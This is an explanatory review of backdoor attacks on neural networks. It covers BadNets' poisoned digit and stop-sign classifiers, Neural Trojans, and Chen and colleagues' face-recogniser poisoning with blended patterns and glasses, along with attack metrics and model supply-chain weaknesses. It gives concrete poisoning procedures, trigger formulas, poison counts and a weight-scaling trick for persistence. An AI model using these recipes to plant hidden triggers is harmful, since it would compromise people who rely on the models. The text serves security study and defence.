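# Backdoor attacks on neural networks, from the founding papers of 2017 to poisoned pretraining data

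## What a backdoor in a neural network is and how it is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that somebody has put there on purpose. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose. A trigger can be a few bright pixels in the corner of a photograph, a particular pair of glasses or a rare phrase. The name comes from older computer security, where a backdoor is malicious code that lets an intruder in, for instance when they type a secret password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) discuss the parallel at length in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. However, an analyst can get some idea of what a suspicious program does by reading it, but can learn far less by reading the very large collection of numbers that makes up most of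 a neural network.

### How a classifier learns, and what its test leaves out

Most of the early research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The standard small example reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. The network takes an image's 784 brightness values as input. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The final layer outputs ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. Training normally changes only the parameters and leaves the architecture, the layout of layers and connections, fixed.

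Training means finding parameters that make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label on a training example. The training program takes a random handful of examples, works out which way to move each parameter to lower their loss, moves all the parameters a little that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. It never checks whether a label is right. Suppose a few hundred images of digits other than 7 have a white square in the corner and the label 7. A model that treats the square as strong evidence for a 7 has a lower loss than one that ignores it, so training moves the parameters toward treating the square as evidence. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that mislabelled examples have some extra influence, because the usual update gives more weight to examples on which the model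 does badly.

Developers test a trained model on labelled examples kept out of training, called the validation set, and count how many it gets right. This gives a good estimate of accuracy on new inputs that resemble the validation set, but not on kinds of input that the set lacks. In *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues imagine a customer who outsources training and accepts the finished model if its validation accuracy reaches a required figure. If no validation image has a white square in the corner, the score is the same whether the model reads such images correctly or calls every one of them a 7. Adding a million more clean digits would measure accuracy more precisely but still wouldn't test images with the square. The customer can't test every possible image either, because even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits.

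### The definition

Gu and colleagues wrote the idea down as a condition on functions. Let P be a predicate, here a function that takes any input and returns 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Let f be the model that honest training would have produced, and g the model that the victim actually receives. In slightly tidied form, g has a backdoor if

- g(x) = f(x) wherever P(x) = 0, and
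- g(x) = l(x), with l(x) different from f(x), wherever P(x) = 1.

The function l is the attacker's rule for what the model should output on a triggered input. It is usually a constant, called the target label, so that every triggered image is classified as a 7, for example. It can also depend on the input, such as by labeling each digit as the next one up. For a language model, l(x) is a text or an action, usually called the payload.

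*BadNets* requires only that a backdoored model's accuracy on the user's validation set not fall below the required figure. Exact agreement with a clean model on clean inputs is an ideal, since even two clean training runs from different random starting points will disagree about some images. On triggered inputs, some attackers will accept any wrong answer.

### Three numbers

Experimenters can't check the definition on every possible input, so they test a sample. They take a clean test set and make a second version with the trigger added, where T(x) commonly denotes input x with the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The poison rate describes the training data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives it as M/N, where M is the number of poisoned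 training examples and N is the total number of training examples.

Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images, all labeled 7, to a training set that then holds 50,000 images, for a poison rate of 1%. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of each digit. A model trained on clean data gets 9,800 of them right and the backdoored model gets 9,790, so clean accuracy is 97.9% instead of 98.0%, a gap too small to notice. The experimenter then adds the white square to the 9,000 test images that are not sevens. The backdoored model classifies 8,730 of them as 7, for an attack success rate of 97%.

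Why leave out the sevens? A seven with a square on it that comes out as a 7 is a correct answer, and the honest model would have given it too. Count the sevens, and an honest model that ignores the square entirely gets an "attack success rate" of about 10%. In a task with two equally common classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, it would get about 50%. Turner and colleagues therefore build the exclusion into their formula, with t for the target label and y for the true one:

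attack success rate = Pr[ g(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) does the same. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, defines the success rate as backdoor activations divided by all triggered inputs and mentions no exclusion. Success rates from two papers may therefore have different denominators, which matters most when there are few classes. Even with the exclusion, a model with no backdoor won't score exactly zero, because it misreads an occasional digit as a 7.

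The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so it depends on the size of the training set. Poisoning 500 examples takes the attacker the same work whether they make up 1% of a set of 50,000 or 0.01% of a set of five million. The rate also depends on whether the total includes examples the attacker added. If an attacker adds 5,000 stamped copies to 50,000 clean images, the poison rate is 10% measured against the original set and 9.1% measured against the enlarged one.

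### Two things that look similar

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) recalls the famous case of a panda photograph that a network labelled a gibbon with great confidence after changes too small for people to see. The attacker searched for a weakness the network already had. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can therefore choose the pattern in advance; Gu and colleagues report that their attack on a traffic-sign detector worked with every sticker they tried. One rough way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is to show the altered input to an untampered model of the same design. Adversarial changes often fool other models too, whereas a backdoor trigger, such as a white square in the corner, should have no effect.

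Data poisoning is a method, and planting a backdoor is only one of its uses. The older use is to lower a model's overall accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) compare the two uses on three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network, with 8,000 training images per dataset. When they gave 20% of the MNIST images random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. When they instead put a white 3 × 3 square on 20% of the images and changed those labels to 0, accuracy was still 89.80%, but the model classified 98.84% of the non-zero digits with the square as 0.

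The contrast isn't always that clear. Their random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point to the wrong labels, so the crude attack was barely visible there too. Turner and colleagues observe that expressive models in general can memorise bad examples without getting worse on clean ones. Attackers want a backdoor to be hard to notice, but they don't always succeed. One linear classifier with a backdoor lost 3.3 points on a harder set of clothing images, which an attentive customer might well notice. Attackers can also use poisoning without a trigger, to make a model misclassify a few inputs they picked beforehand.

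### What the attacker can touch

How worrying a backdoor attack is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by these criteria and by the stage in a system's life at which they happen. Four kinds of attacker access matter most for backdoors.

An attacker may control only some of the data, as when someone uploads pictures that a developer later collects, or when one employee on a labelling team is dishonest. Chen and colleagues study the hardest version of this case, in which the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the rest of the training set. A contractor or cloud provider who runs the training can poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write the parameters in by hand, as *BadNets* assumes. Someone who downloads a published model,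 alters its weights and uploads it again may have no training data, but *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) showed that such an attacker can still insert a backdoor. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to it, and an attacker may be one of them.

Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, trace most of the exposure to convenience, with people using others' data, computers or finished models because their own would cost too much. The kind of access also determines what evidence remains. A careful person might find the poisoned examples in a dataset, but the buyer of an altered model can inspect only the weights.

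### Geigel's Trojan and the papers of 2017

The phrase "neural network Trojan" is older than this line of research. Geigel (2013) used it for a network whose weights held a malicious program's payload alongside the data for the network's real task. When a specific input arrived, the system interpreted the stored data as that payload. "Trojan" here meant computer code, and the attack needed modified software around the network as well as a compromised training set. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by a Purdue University group, later distinguished its own attack from Geigel's. His kind of network outputs encoded commands, such as one that deletes files, while theirs gives a wrong answer on the task it was built for. In the attacks studied from 2017 on, the harm comes from the model's own output rather than from a program hidden in its weights.

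Four groups described backdoor attacks on neural networks within months of each other. The Purdue report is dated only 2017, but it cites work from April, so it was written in that month or later. *BadNets* appeared in August, and it is unclear which of the two came first. *Neural Trojans* followed in October. The paper by Chen and colleagues came out in December and describes the other three as concurrent and independent. Liu, Ma and colleagues presented the Purdue attack at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2018. Later authors often credit *BadNets* with introducing backdoor attacks, though Chen and colleagues also present them as a new type of attack.

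*Neural Trojans* is the least known of the four, but it already has most of the pieces. Liu, Xie and Srivastava imagine a company that buys a face recogniser for its doors from a vendor who has trained it to identify a spy as an employee. Their trigger is a whole input of a kind the buyer did not anticipate, rather than a mark added to an ordinary input. In the experiment, the networks classified handwritten digits, and the triggers were fours printed in computer fonts. They trained ten networks, each on 60,000 MNIST images plus 864 printed fours (a poison rate of 1.4%), with a different digit as the target label each time. On new printed fours, the networks gave the target label 99.2% of the time on average, which the paper calls the Trojan activation rate. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for a network without a Trojan. One of the ten networks had 4 as its target, so its target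 label was the correct answer, a case that the stricter definition excludes. Leaving that network out changes the average little, since the other nine still averaged 99.1% if it scored 100%.

The same paper tries three mitigations:

- Screening the inputs. Ten decision trees, one per digit, learn what legitimate images look like, and the system rejects anything that no tree accepts. This caught 99.8% of the triggers and also turned away 12.2% of the legitimate digits. If one input in ten thousand is a trigger, that means more than 1,200 false alarms for each real one.
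- Retraining. The buyer continues training on up to 12,000 legitimate images in the hope of overwriting the Trojan. The activation rate fell to 5.9%, at a cost of about two points of clean accuracy. The buyer needs labelled data and a network whose weights are open to change.
- Preprocessing. An autoencoder, a second network that has learned to reproduce legitimate images and distorts most others, sits in front of the purchased one. It disabled 90.2% of the triggers and brought average clean accuracy down to 95.41%, and it works even on a sealed network.

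Screening and preprocessing both rely on the whole trigger image looking different from normal inputs, as a printed four does. A handwritten three with nine altered pixels in the corner is still mostly a handwritten three, so the results for printed fours are a poor guide to how either method would handle it. Retraining doesn't rely on this difference, but nobody had designed these ten networks to withstand retraining.

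## How BadNets planted a backdoor through the training set

In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors. People without that much hardware paid a cloud company to train a model for them, or downloaded one that was already trained. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, at New York University, wanted to know what a dishonest supplier could do without being caught. Kang Liu joined them for the journal version of *BadNets*, published in 2019 with the same experiments and main results.

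BadNets considers two situations. In outsourced training, the customer sends the trainer a set of labelled images and a description of the network, including the size of each layer, and gets back only the parameters. The customer requires a minimum accuracy, which might come from a contract or from a simpler model trained in-house. The attacker never sees the customer's validation images and must return a network with the requested layout.

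In the other situation, the customer downloads a finished model and retrains part of it for a related task, a practice called transfer learning. This is harder for the attacker, because the customer finishes the training on private data. Gu and colleagues set three conditions for success. The downloaded model has to be accurate at its advertised task, the retrained model has to be accurate at the new one, and when the trigger appears, the retrained model has to give a different answer from an honestly trained model. The attacker can't count on choosing that answer, because they don't know which classes the customer will add.

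### A second network folded into the first

An attacker who could redesign the network could easily build in a backdoor by adding two networks alongside the honest digit classifier. One would be a copy of the classifier with its labels shifted, and the other would only detect the trigger. The system would output the shifted copy's answer when the trigger was present and the honest classifier's answer otherwise. But the customer specified the layout and would notice the extra parts. The attack therefore depended on whether the original network, with no added layers or neurons, could do the work of all three if it had the right weights.

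Nobody has to work out those weights by hand, because ordinary training on poisoned data finds them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a random share p of the training images and copy them.
2. Stamp the trigger onto each copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the specified network on the whole collection.

The original images stay in the training set with their true labels. The set therefore contains pairs of images that are identical except for the trigger and have different labels, and the network can fit both only by using the trigger. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size (how far each update moves the parameters) or the number of images per update to get the training error to settle. Unlike a hired trainer, someone who only contributes data can't make these changes.

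### Ninety backdoored digit readers

The digit network is a small convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so each filter responds to one kind of local shape wherever it occurs. Two of these layers are followed by two fully connected layers, in which every value depends on every value in the previous layer. When trained on clean data, the network classifies 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly.

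The two triggers were a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in the clean images, so an ordinary digit can't set off the backdoor.

In the first set of attacks, the trigger turns one digit into one other digit, such as a 1 into a 5. BadNets tested all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's 0.5%, and for some pairs it was slightly below. For triggered digits, an error means the network didn't give the attacker's label, and the highest error rate was 0.09%, for ones that should have come out as fives. The standard MNIST test set has 1,135 ones, so 0.09% is one image. No other digit has as many test images, and every other pair had a lower error rate, so the other 89 attacks apparently didn't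 fail on a single image. Triggered digits were easier for these networks than clean ones because one pixel determined the label.

The all-to-all attack doesn't allow that shortcut, because the network must still recognize each stamped digit to label it as the next one up. The backdoored network's average error was 0.56% on triggered digits and 0.48% on clean ones, both close to the 0.50% clean error of a network trained without poisoned data. Nines had the highest error both with and without the trigger.

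Gu and colleagues varied the amount of poison, trying training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the images carried the trigger. These are shares of the set after the stamped copies were added, so 50% means one stamped copy of every original image. As the share rose, the network made fewer errors on triggered digits and more on clean ones, but all the error rates they plotted lay between roughly 0.5% and 1.1%. They concluded that the attack works even at 10%, which they considered a relatively small share.

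Ten per cent is a lot. It means adding almost 6,700 stamped copies to 60,000 clean digits, and a plot that starts at 10% can't show how few would be enough. A later paper, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), sets the poison rate as low as a strong backdoor allows, since that makes the backdoor harder to detect. With a 3 × 3 patch as the trigger, 0.1% was enough on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. About 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 99.92%, averaged over ten networks, and clean accuracy was almost exactly that of clean networks. On German traffic signs the same rate, about 39 images, gave 97.90%. A third dataset, with 40 classes of everyday objects, needed 1%, so the minimum depends on the task.

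The same CIFAR-10 experiments also show how often the trigger works on classes the attacker didn't mean to affect, which Gu and colleagues don't report for the 90 digit attacks. The networks gave the target label to 92.16% of triggered images from the intended class, but also to 54.27% of triggered images from classes that were neither source nor target. They had partly learned a simpler rule than the attacker wanted, that the patch means the target class. Adding triggered images of those other classes with their correct labels reduced the 54.27% to 24.55%.

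The simple classifiers that Khan and Abusager backdoored also needed less than 20% poison. At 5%, all three still gave the target label to more than 98% of triggered digits. Logistic regression shows how this could happen, because it has one weight for each pixel and class. If a corner pixel is dark in nearly every clean digit, its weight can grow large without changing how the model classifies clean digits.

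### Stop signs with stickers

To test the attack on a more realistic task than recognising small, centred digits, Gu and colleagues backdoored a detector that finds and classifies signs in photographs taken from a car. A convolutional network extracts features from the photograph, a second part of the detector proposes boxes that might contain a sign, and a third classifies the contents of each box. The dataset has 8,612 images of American roads with a box marked around each sign, and Gu and colleagues sorted the signs into stop, speed-limit and warning classes.

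The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. BadNets used the marked boxes to position and size each sticker, but had no data on the angle of the signs and so couldn't tilt the stickers to match. The main version of the attack aimed to make the network classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. The figures are percentages.

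| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker, read as speed limit | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

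The attack clearly works, but the results on clean images are less clear-cut than those for digits. Gu and colleagues call the average clean accuracy comparable to that of the network without a backdoor, which is true for the yellow square and flower triggers. But the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. A customer who checked the accuracy of each class, not just the average, would have had good reason to question the network.

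The table also doesn't show how often an honest network misreads stickered stop signs, which might happen because the sticker covers part of the sign. With their code, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published a second run of the experiment that used a slightly different split between training and test images. The honest network read fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, against 90.9% to 92.1% for the three backdoored networks, so the stickers alone explain almost none of the effect. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 82.1% to 84.1% for the backdoored networks and 83.3% for the honest one. The 12-point loss in the first run was therefore probably an accident of that run rather than an unavoidable result of the attack.

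A second version of the attack assigns a randomly chosen wrong label to stickered signs of any class. With the yellow square as the sticker, the backdoored network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of stickered ones. The network without a backdoor classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, eight points lower than on clean signs. Random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the backdoored network must be recognising most of the stickered signs to get so few right.

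Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, to test whether the backdoor would work with a physical object as well as a yellow square pasted into a digital image. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Gu and colleagues describe this as the first physical demonstration of a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector. However, a single photograph doesn't show how often the attack would work from a moving car, at a distance or in the rain.

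### The neurons that detect the trigger

In the digit classifiers, training did build something like the imaginary trigger-detecting network. When Gu and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks as images, some seemed dedicated to the trigger.

BadNets found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. The paper explains that road signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, which a single small filter can't match. BadNets therefore compared the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean images and on images with the sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, while the sticker seemed to make no difference to the rest.

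A customer can't easily repeat this comparison, because it requires images with the trigger and the customer doesn't know what the trigger is. In 2017 the New York group suggested instead inspecting the parts of a network that never become active on validation images. An attacker, who knows the trigger, can easily find the neurons, and the next experiment made use of this.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

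Suppose an attacker uploads the backdoored American network and somebody in Sweden downloads it. The Swedish user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, widens the output from three classes to five, and trains the fully connected layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, none of which have stickers.

The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs. A comparison network, which started from an American model without the backdoor, scored 72.7%, so the user would see nothing wrong. On Swedish signs with the yellow square, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%. The comparison network also did slightly worse on these signs, at 70.2%, so the fair measure of the backdoor's effect is the 8.6-point gap between the two networks.

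The abstract of *BadNets* gives a different number, an average drop of 25%. Downloading and retraining a backdoored model causes that drop only if the attacker has first taken a further step, which the journal version calls backdoor strengthening. Before uploading the American network, the attacker multiplies the input weights and biases of the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor k, which makes them respond k times as strongly. The first three columns below are the published results, and the last two compare them with the honest network's 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on stickered ones.

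| k | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on stickered signs (%) | Clean signs: points below honest network | Stickered signs: points below honest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 74.9 | 61.6 | −2.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 1.4 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 4.4 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 7.4 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 10.3 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 39.4 |

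The 25-point drop appears at k = 20. Gu and colleagues report a 3% loss of clean accuracy, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their table. Clean accuracy at k = 20 is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 points below the backdoored network without strengthening. It is 3.0 points below clean accuracy at k = 10. An attacker worried about complaints might prefer k = 10, which achieves most of the effect with clean accuracy only 1.4 points below the honest network.

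The backdoor survives even though the user trains the final layers from scratch, because the trigger neurons sit in the convolutional layers, which the user leaves unchanged. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons respond to stickers on Swedish signs. A training update changes a weight only if the neuron feeding into it is active, and clean Swedish signs rarely activate the trigger neurons. The new weights leading out of those neurons therefore probably stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, strong signals would then pass through these weights and scramble the answer. This would also explain why strengthening works, and why the attacker can cause wrong answers but can't choose which ones.

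The loss of accuracy on clean signs suggests that the separation isn't perfect. If the trigger neurons were inactive on clean Swedish signs, multiplying their output by 20 would change nothing there. So they presumably respond a little to some signs without stickers.

The experiment tests model reuse only with the convolutional layers frozen. Retraining every layer could weaken the trigger neurons, and later attackers designed backdoors to survive such retraining.

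### The model supply chain

None of this matters much unless people download models from strangers without checking them. The 2017 version therefore surveyed how users find, download and retrain shared models, a process it called the "model supply chain" by analogy with physical products. The journal version's new subtitle omits the phrase, but the idea caught on, as titles like *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) show.

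The survey mainly covered the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that in 2017 was a popular source of models for the Caffe software. Its links usually led to a short description of a model, with the address of the weights file and, ideally, a hash of that file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. It changes if anyone alters the file, so a user can recompute it after downloading and compare it with the published one. An attacker could break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file in transit if the connection wasn't encrypted. BadNets also noted that an attacker could more simply edit the wiki to point a link at a backdoored model.

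By 2019 the zoo listed 44 models, and Gu and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 descriptions it linked to gave no hash. The description of one popular model, Network in Network, gave a hash that didn't match the file. That description had 63 stars and 25 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that somebody had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Still, the lack of comments about it suggests that hardly anyone was checking. Caffe had a download script that checked hashes correctly, but the script failed on 22 of the 27 models.

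The journal version also examines Keras, another widely used software library, which downloaded weights automatically and was supposed to check them against a hash. Gu and colleagues replaced the expected hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug in its checking function.

The survey found careless habits but no backdoored models. The remedies BadNets recommends, hashes and digital signatures, solve only part of the problem. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it will still be valid if the publisher trained the backdoor into the model.

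Even that partial protection has been slow to arrive. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), software companies that met to discuss supply-chain security in September 2024 still listed as an open problem how to tell whether a copy of Llama, Meta's language model, on the repository Hugging Face is really Llama. NVIDIA now signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that anyone who downloads a model for use on a server still has to set up the signature check manually.

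### Visible stickers, wrong labels and a powerful attacker

When a customer outsources training, the attacker doesn't need to hide the poisoned images, because the customer never sees them. An attacker who slips images into someone else's dataset has to be more careful. A person checking the labels would throw out a photograph of a stop sign labeled "speed limit", even without noticing the yellow sticker. Later attacks avoided this problem by using correctly labeled images.

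The sticker is also in plain view, both in the training images and on the street. That may not matter much for road signs, which often have stickers on them. It would matter more where a person, such as a guard standing next to a face scanner, sees the same input as the model. The single-pixel digit trigger is much harder to notice, but it is hard to change one pixel at a fixed position by placing a physical object in front of a camera.

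Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls training, which is more power than the basic attack needed. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* learned their backdoors from about 50 images under ordinary training settings, and Khan and Abusager used standard software with no special adjustments. But an attacker is in a much weaker position if they have never seen the victim's data, don't know what kind of network the victim will train, and can add only a few images of their own. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether such an attacker could succeed.

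## How a few dozen poisoned photographs backdoored a face recogniser

Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this weaker attacker later in 2017. They imagine an office that has replaced its badges with a face recogniser. Someone on the team that collects the training photographs wants to be recognised as a senior employee who can open most of the doors. This insider can only add a few labelled photographs to the training set.

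Most earlier research on poisoning assumed a more powerful attacker, who usually knew the network or some of the training data and could often supply about 20% of the training set. For the face data in this experiment, that would be more than 100,000 forged photographs. A company that trains its own models on its own machines is safe from the dishonest contractor in BadNets, but this insider could still poison its training data.

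### The face data and the two networks

The photographs came from YouTube Aligned Face, a public collection of faces taken from video frames. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They kept ten images per person for testing and set aside a separate portion for the attacker, who therefore never used a training image. But neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if frames from one video landed in both the attacker's portion and the training set, the attacker's faces resembled the training faces more closely than an outsider's would.

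Most of the experiments used DeepID, a nine-layer network trained from scratch on this data, which recognised 97.83% of clean test images. The other network, VGG-Face, has 38 layers and had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. Chen and colleagues retrained only its last layer, so the poisoned photographs could affect only that layer. This setup represents a defender who has plenty of clean data from elsewhere. VGG-Face recognised 99.56% of clean test images.

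A face-recognition door lock that always picked the most likely employee would let strangers in, so Chen and colleagues accepted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. They counted anything lower as "not sure". The attacks had to exceed the same threshold.

### A single photograph as the trigger

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a "key" and divide their attacks into two families. In one, the key is a single photograph, for instance of the attacker, and the backdoor should respond to that photograph and to slightly different versions of it. If k is the photograph, written as a list of pixel values from 0 to 255, the set of triggered inputs is

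Σ(k) = { clip(k + δ), with every entry of δ between −5 and 5 }

where "clip" pulls any value that leaves the range back to 0 or 255. The attacker draws five of these noisy copies, labels them as the target person and adds them to the training set.

Five poisoned photographs were enough to backdoor the face recogniser DeepID. In ten runs with different photographs and targets, it gave the target label to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies every time, with a probability close to 1. Its accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

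The test was easy, though, because two real photographs of the same person differ by far more than 5 brightness levels out of 255, a change people can't see. The result shows that the network memorised one picture and images almost identical to it, but not that the attacker could get in the next morning, when the camera would see him in different light.

### A pattern blended into the whole image

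In the other family, the key is a pattern that the attacker can combine with any face. The simplest way is to blend the two images:

blended image = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here x is the photograph, k is the pattern, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern. With α = 0.2, the blended pixel is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. With α = 0.02 it is 197, a change nobody would notice, and with α = 0.5 it is 125.

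The attacker can use a different α in training and at test time. The pattern in the training photographs should be faint because somebody may look through them. When the attacker uses the backdoor, a person may not be watching, and a stronger pattern works better. After training with 115 photographs containing a pattern of random noise at α = 0.2, DeepID gave the target label to 1.83% of faces when the test images had α = 0.1, 53.74% at α = 0.2 and 97.43% at α = 0.5. The pattern also produced the target label with no face behind it. The network probably learned to treat the pattern as evidence for the target person, so a stronger pattern counted as more evidence.

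A Hello Kitty cartoon added to 115 training photographs at α = 0.02 gave an 83.00% success rate on test images with α = 0.2. The noise needed a higher α in training, but it is still hard to see at α = 0.2, where the cartoon looks like a watermark.

Very faint patterns reduce accuracy on clean photographs. With 1,154 Hello Kitty images at α = 0.02, clean accuracy fell to 95.59%, probably because those images are almost ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

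### Glasses as the trigger

Blending changes every pixel, so at test time the attacker needs access to the picture after the camera has taken it. Glasses avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues took pictures of purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses from the internet and pasted them onto faces:

- where the glasses are, new pixel = α · k + (1 − α) · x
- everywhere else, new pixel = x

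With α = 1, the glasses are opaque, as if the person were wearing them. Chen and colleagues call this "accessory injection". In the "blended accessory" version, the attacker uses α = 0.2 in the training images, so that someone checking them sees only a faint tint around the eyes. At test time, the attacker uses α = 1 by putting on the glasses.

The table shows some of the numbers of poisoned photographs they tried and the success rates. The sunglasses are the medium of three sizes.

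| Trigger | α in training | α at test time | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single photograph | – | – | 5 images: 100% | 5 images: 100% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 images: 97.43% | 11 images: 99.86% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 230 images: 95.70% | 1,154 images: 92.70% |
| Purple sunglasses | 1 | 1 | 57 images: about 90% | 230 images: 93.13% |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 0.2 | 1 | 57 images: over 90% | 1,154 images: 95.12% |

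The claim in the abstract that around 50 poisoned photographs give a success rate above 90% comes from the sunglasses on DeepID and doesn't hold generally. With 57 faint copies of the large black-framed glasses, the success rate was 7.25%, and the black frames needed about ten times as many images as the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. VGG-Face's clean training made most of the attacks harder, but the noise pattern needed only 11 images there, and the researchers don't explain why.

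Other pairs of glasses never set off the backdoor, so a stranger in sunglasses wouldn't get in by accident. A defender who suspects a backdoor has to work out which accessory is the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything.

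### The poisoned share of one person's photographs

Fifty-seven photographs out of 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.01%. All 57 carry the same person's name, so their share of the photographs under that name is also relevant.

Chen and colleagues picked the target at random and don't report how many images that person had. Each person had about 468 images on average, or roughly 460 without the ten test images. Everyone had at least 100, or 90 without the test images. The true shares are slightly higher than these estimates because the attacker's supply of faces also came from the 600,000 images.

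| Poisoned images | Share of all images | Share of the target's images, average person | Share of the target's images, smallest folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1% | 5% |
| 57 | 0.01% | 11% | 39% |
| 115 | 0.02% | 20% | 56% |
| 577 | 0.1% | 56% | 87% |

In the sunglasses attack, poisoned images made up between a ninth and two fifths of the training photographs labelled as the target, unless the target had unusually many photographs. An insider could still feasibly add that many, but a figure of 0.01% makes the attack sound much subtler than it was.

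The way DeepID was trained makes the target's own folder matter even more. Because some people had many more images than others, each epoch (one round of training) used 90 randomly drawn images per person, or 115,470 in all. If the target has m genuine training images and the attacker adds n, the expected poisoned share of an epoch is

n / ((n + m) × 1,283)

For an average target and n = 57, about 10 of the 90 images are poisoned, which is again roughly 0.01% of the epoch, so the balancing makes hardly any difference. For a target with only 90 images, about 35 of the 90 are poisoned, and the share triples to 0.03%. The total number of photographs doesn't appear in the formula, so the network would still train on the poisoned ones just as often if the company added a million pictures of its other employees.

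This calculation assumes that the poisoned images compete with the genuine ones for the 90 places. Chen and colleagues tested 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 poisoned images, which are almost exactly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, so they may have thought of the poison as a share of each epoch. If they showed the network all 57 poisoned images in every epoch, on top of the 90, the poisoned share of the target's images would be 39% whatever the size of the folder.

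The share of poisoned photographs also affects who would notice them. Someone checking random photographs from the whole collection has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a poisoned one each time, but someone who opens the target's folder would find that about one picture in nine shows a different person. Making the glasses faint doesn't hide this, because the face behind them is plainly a stranger's.

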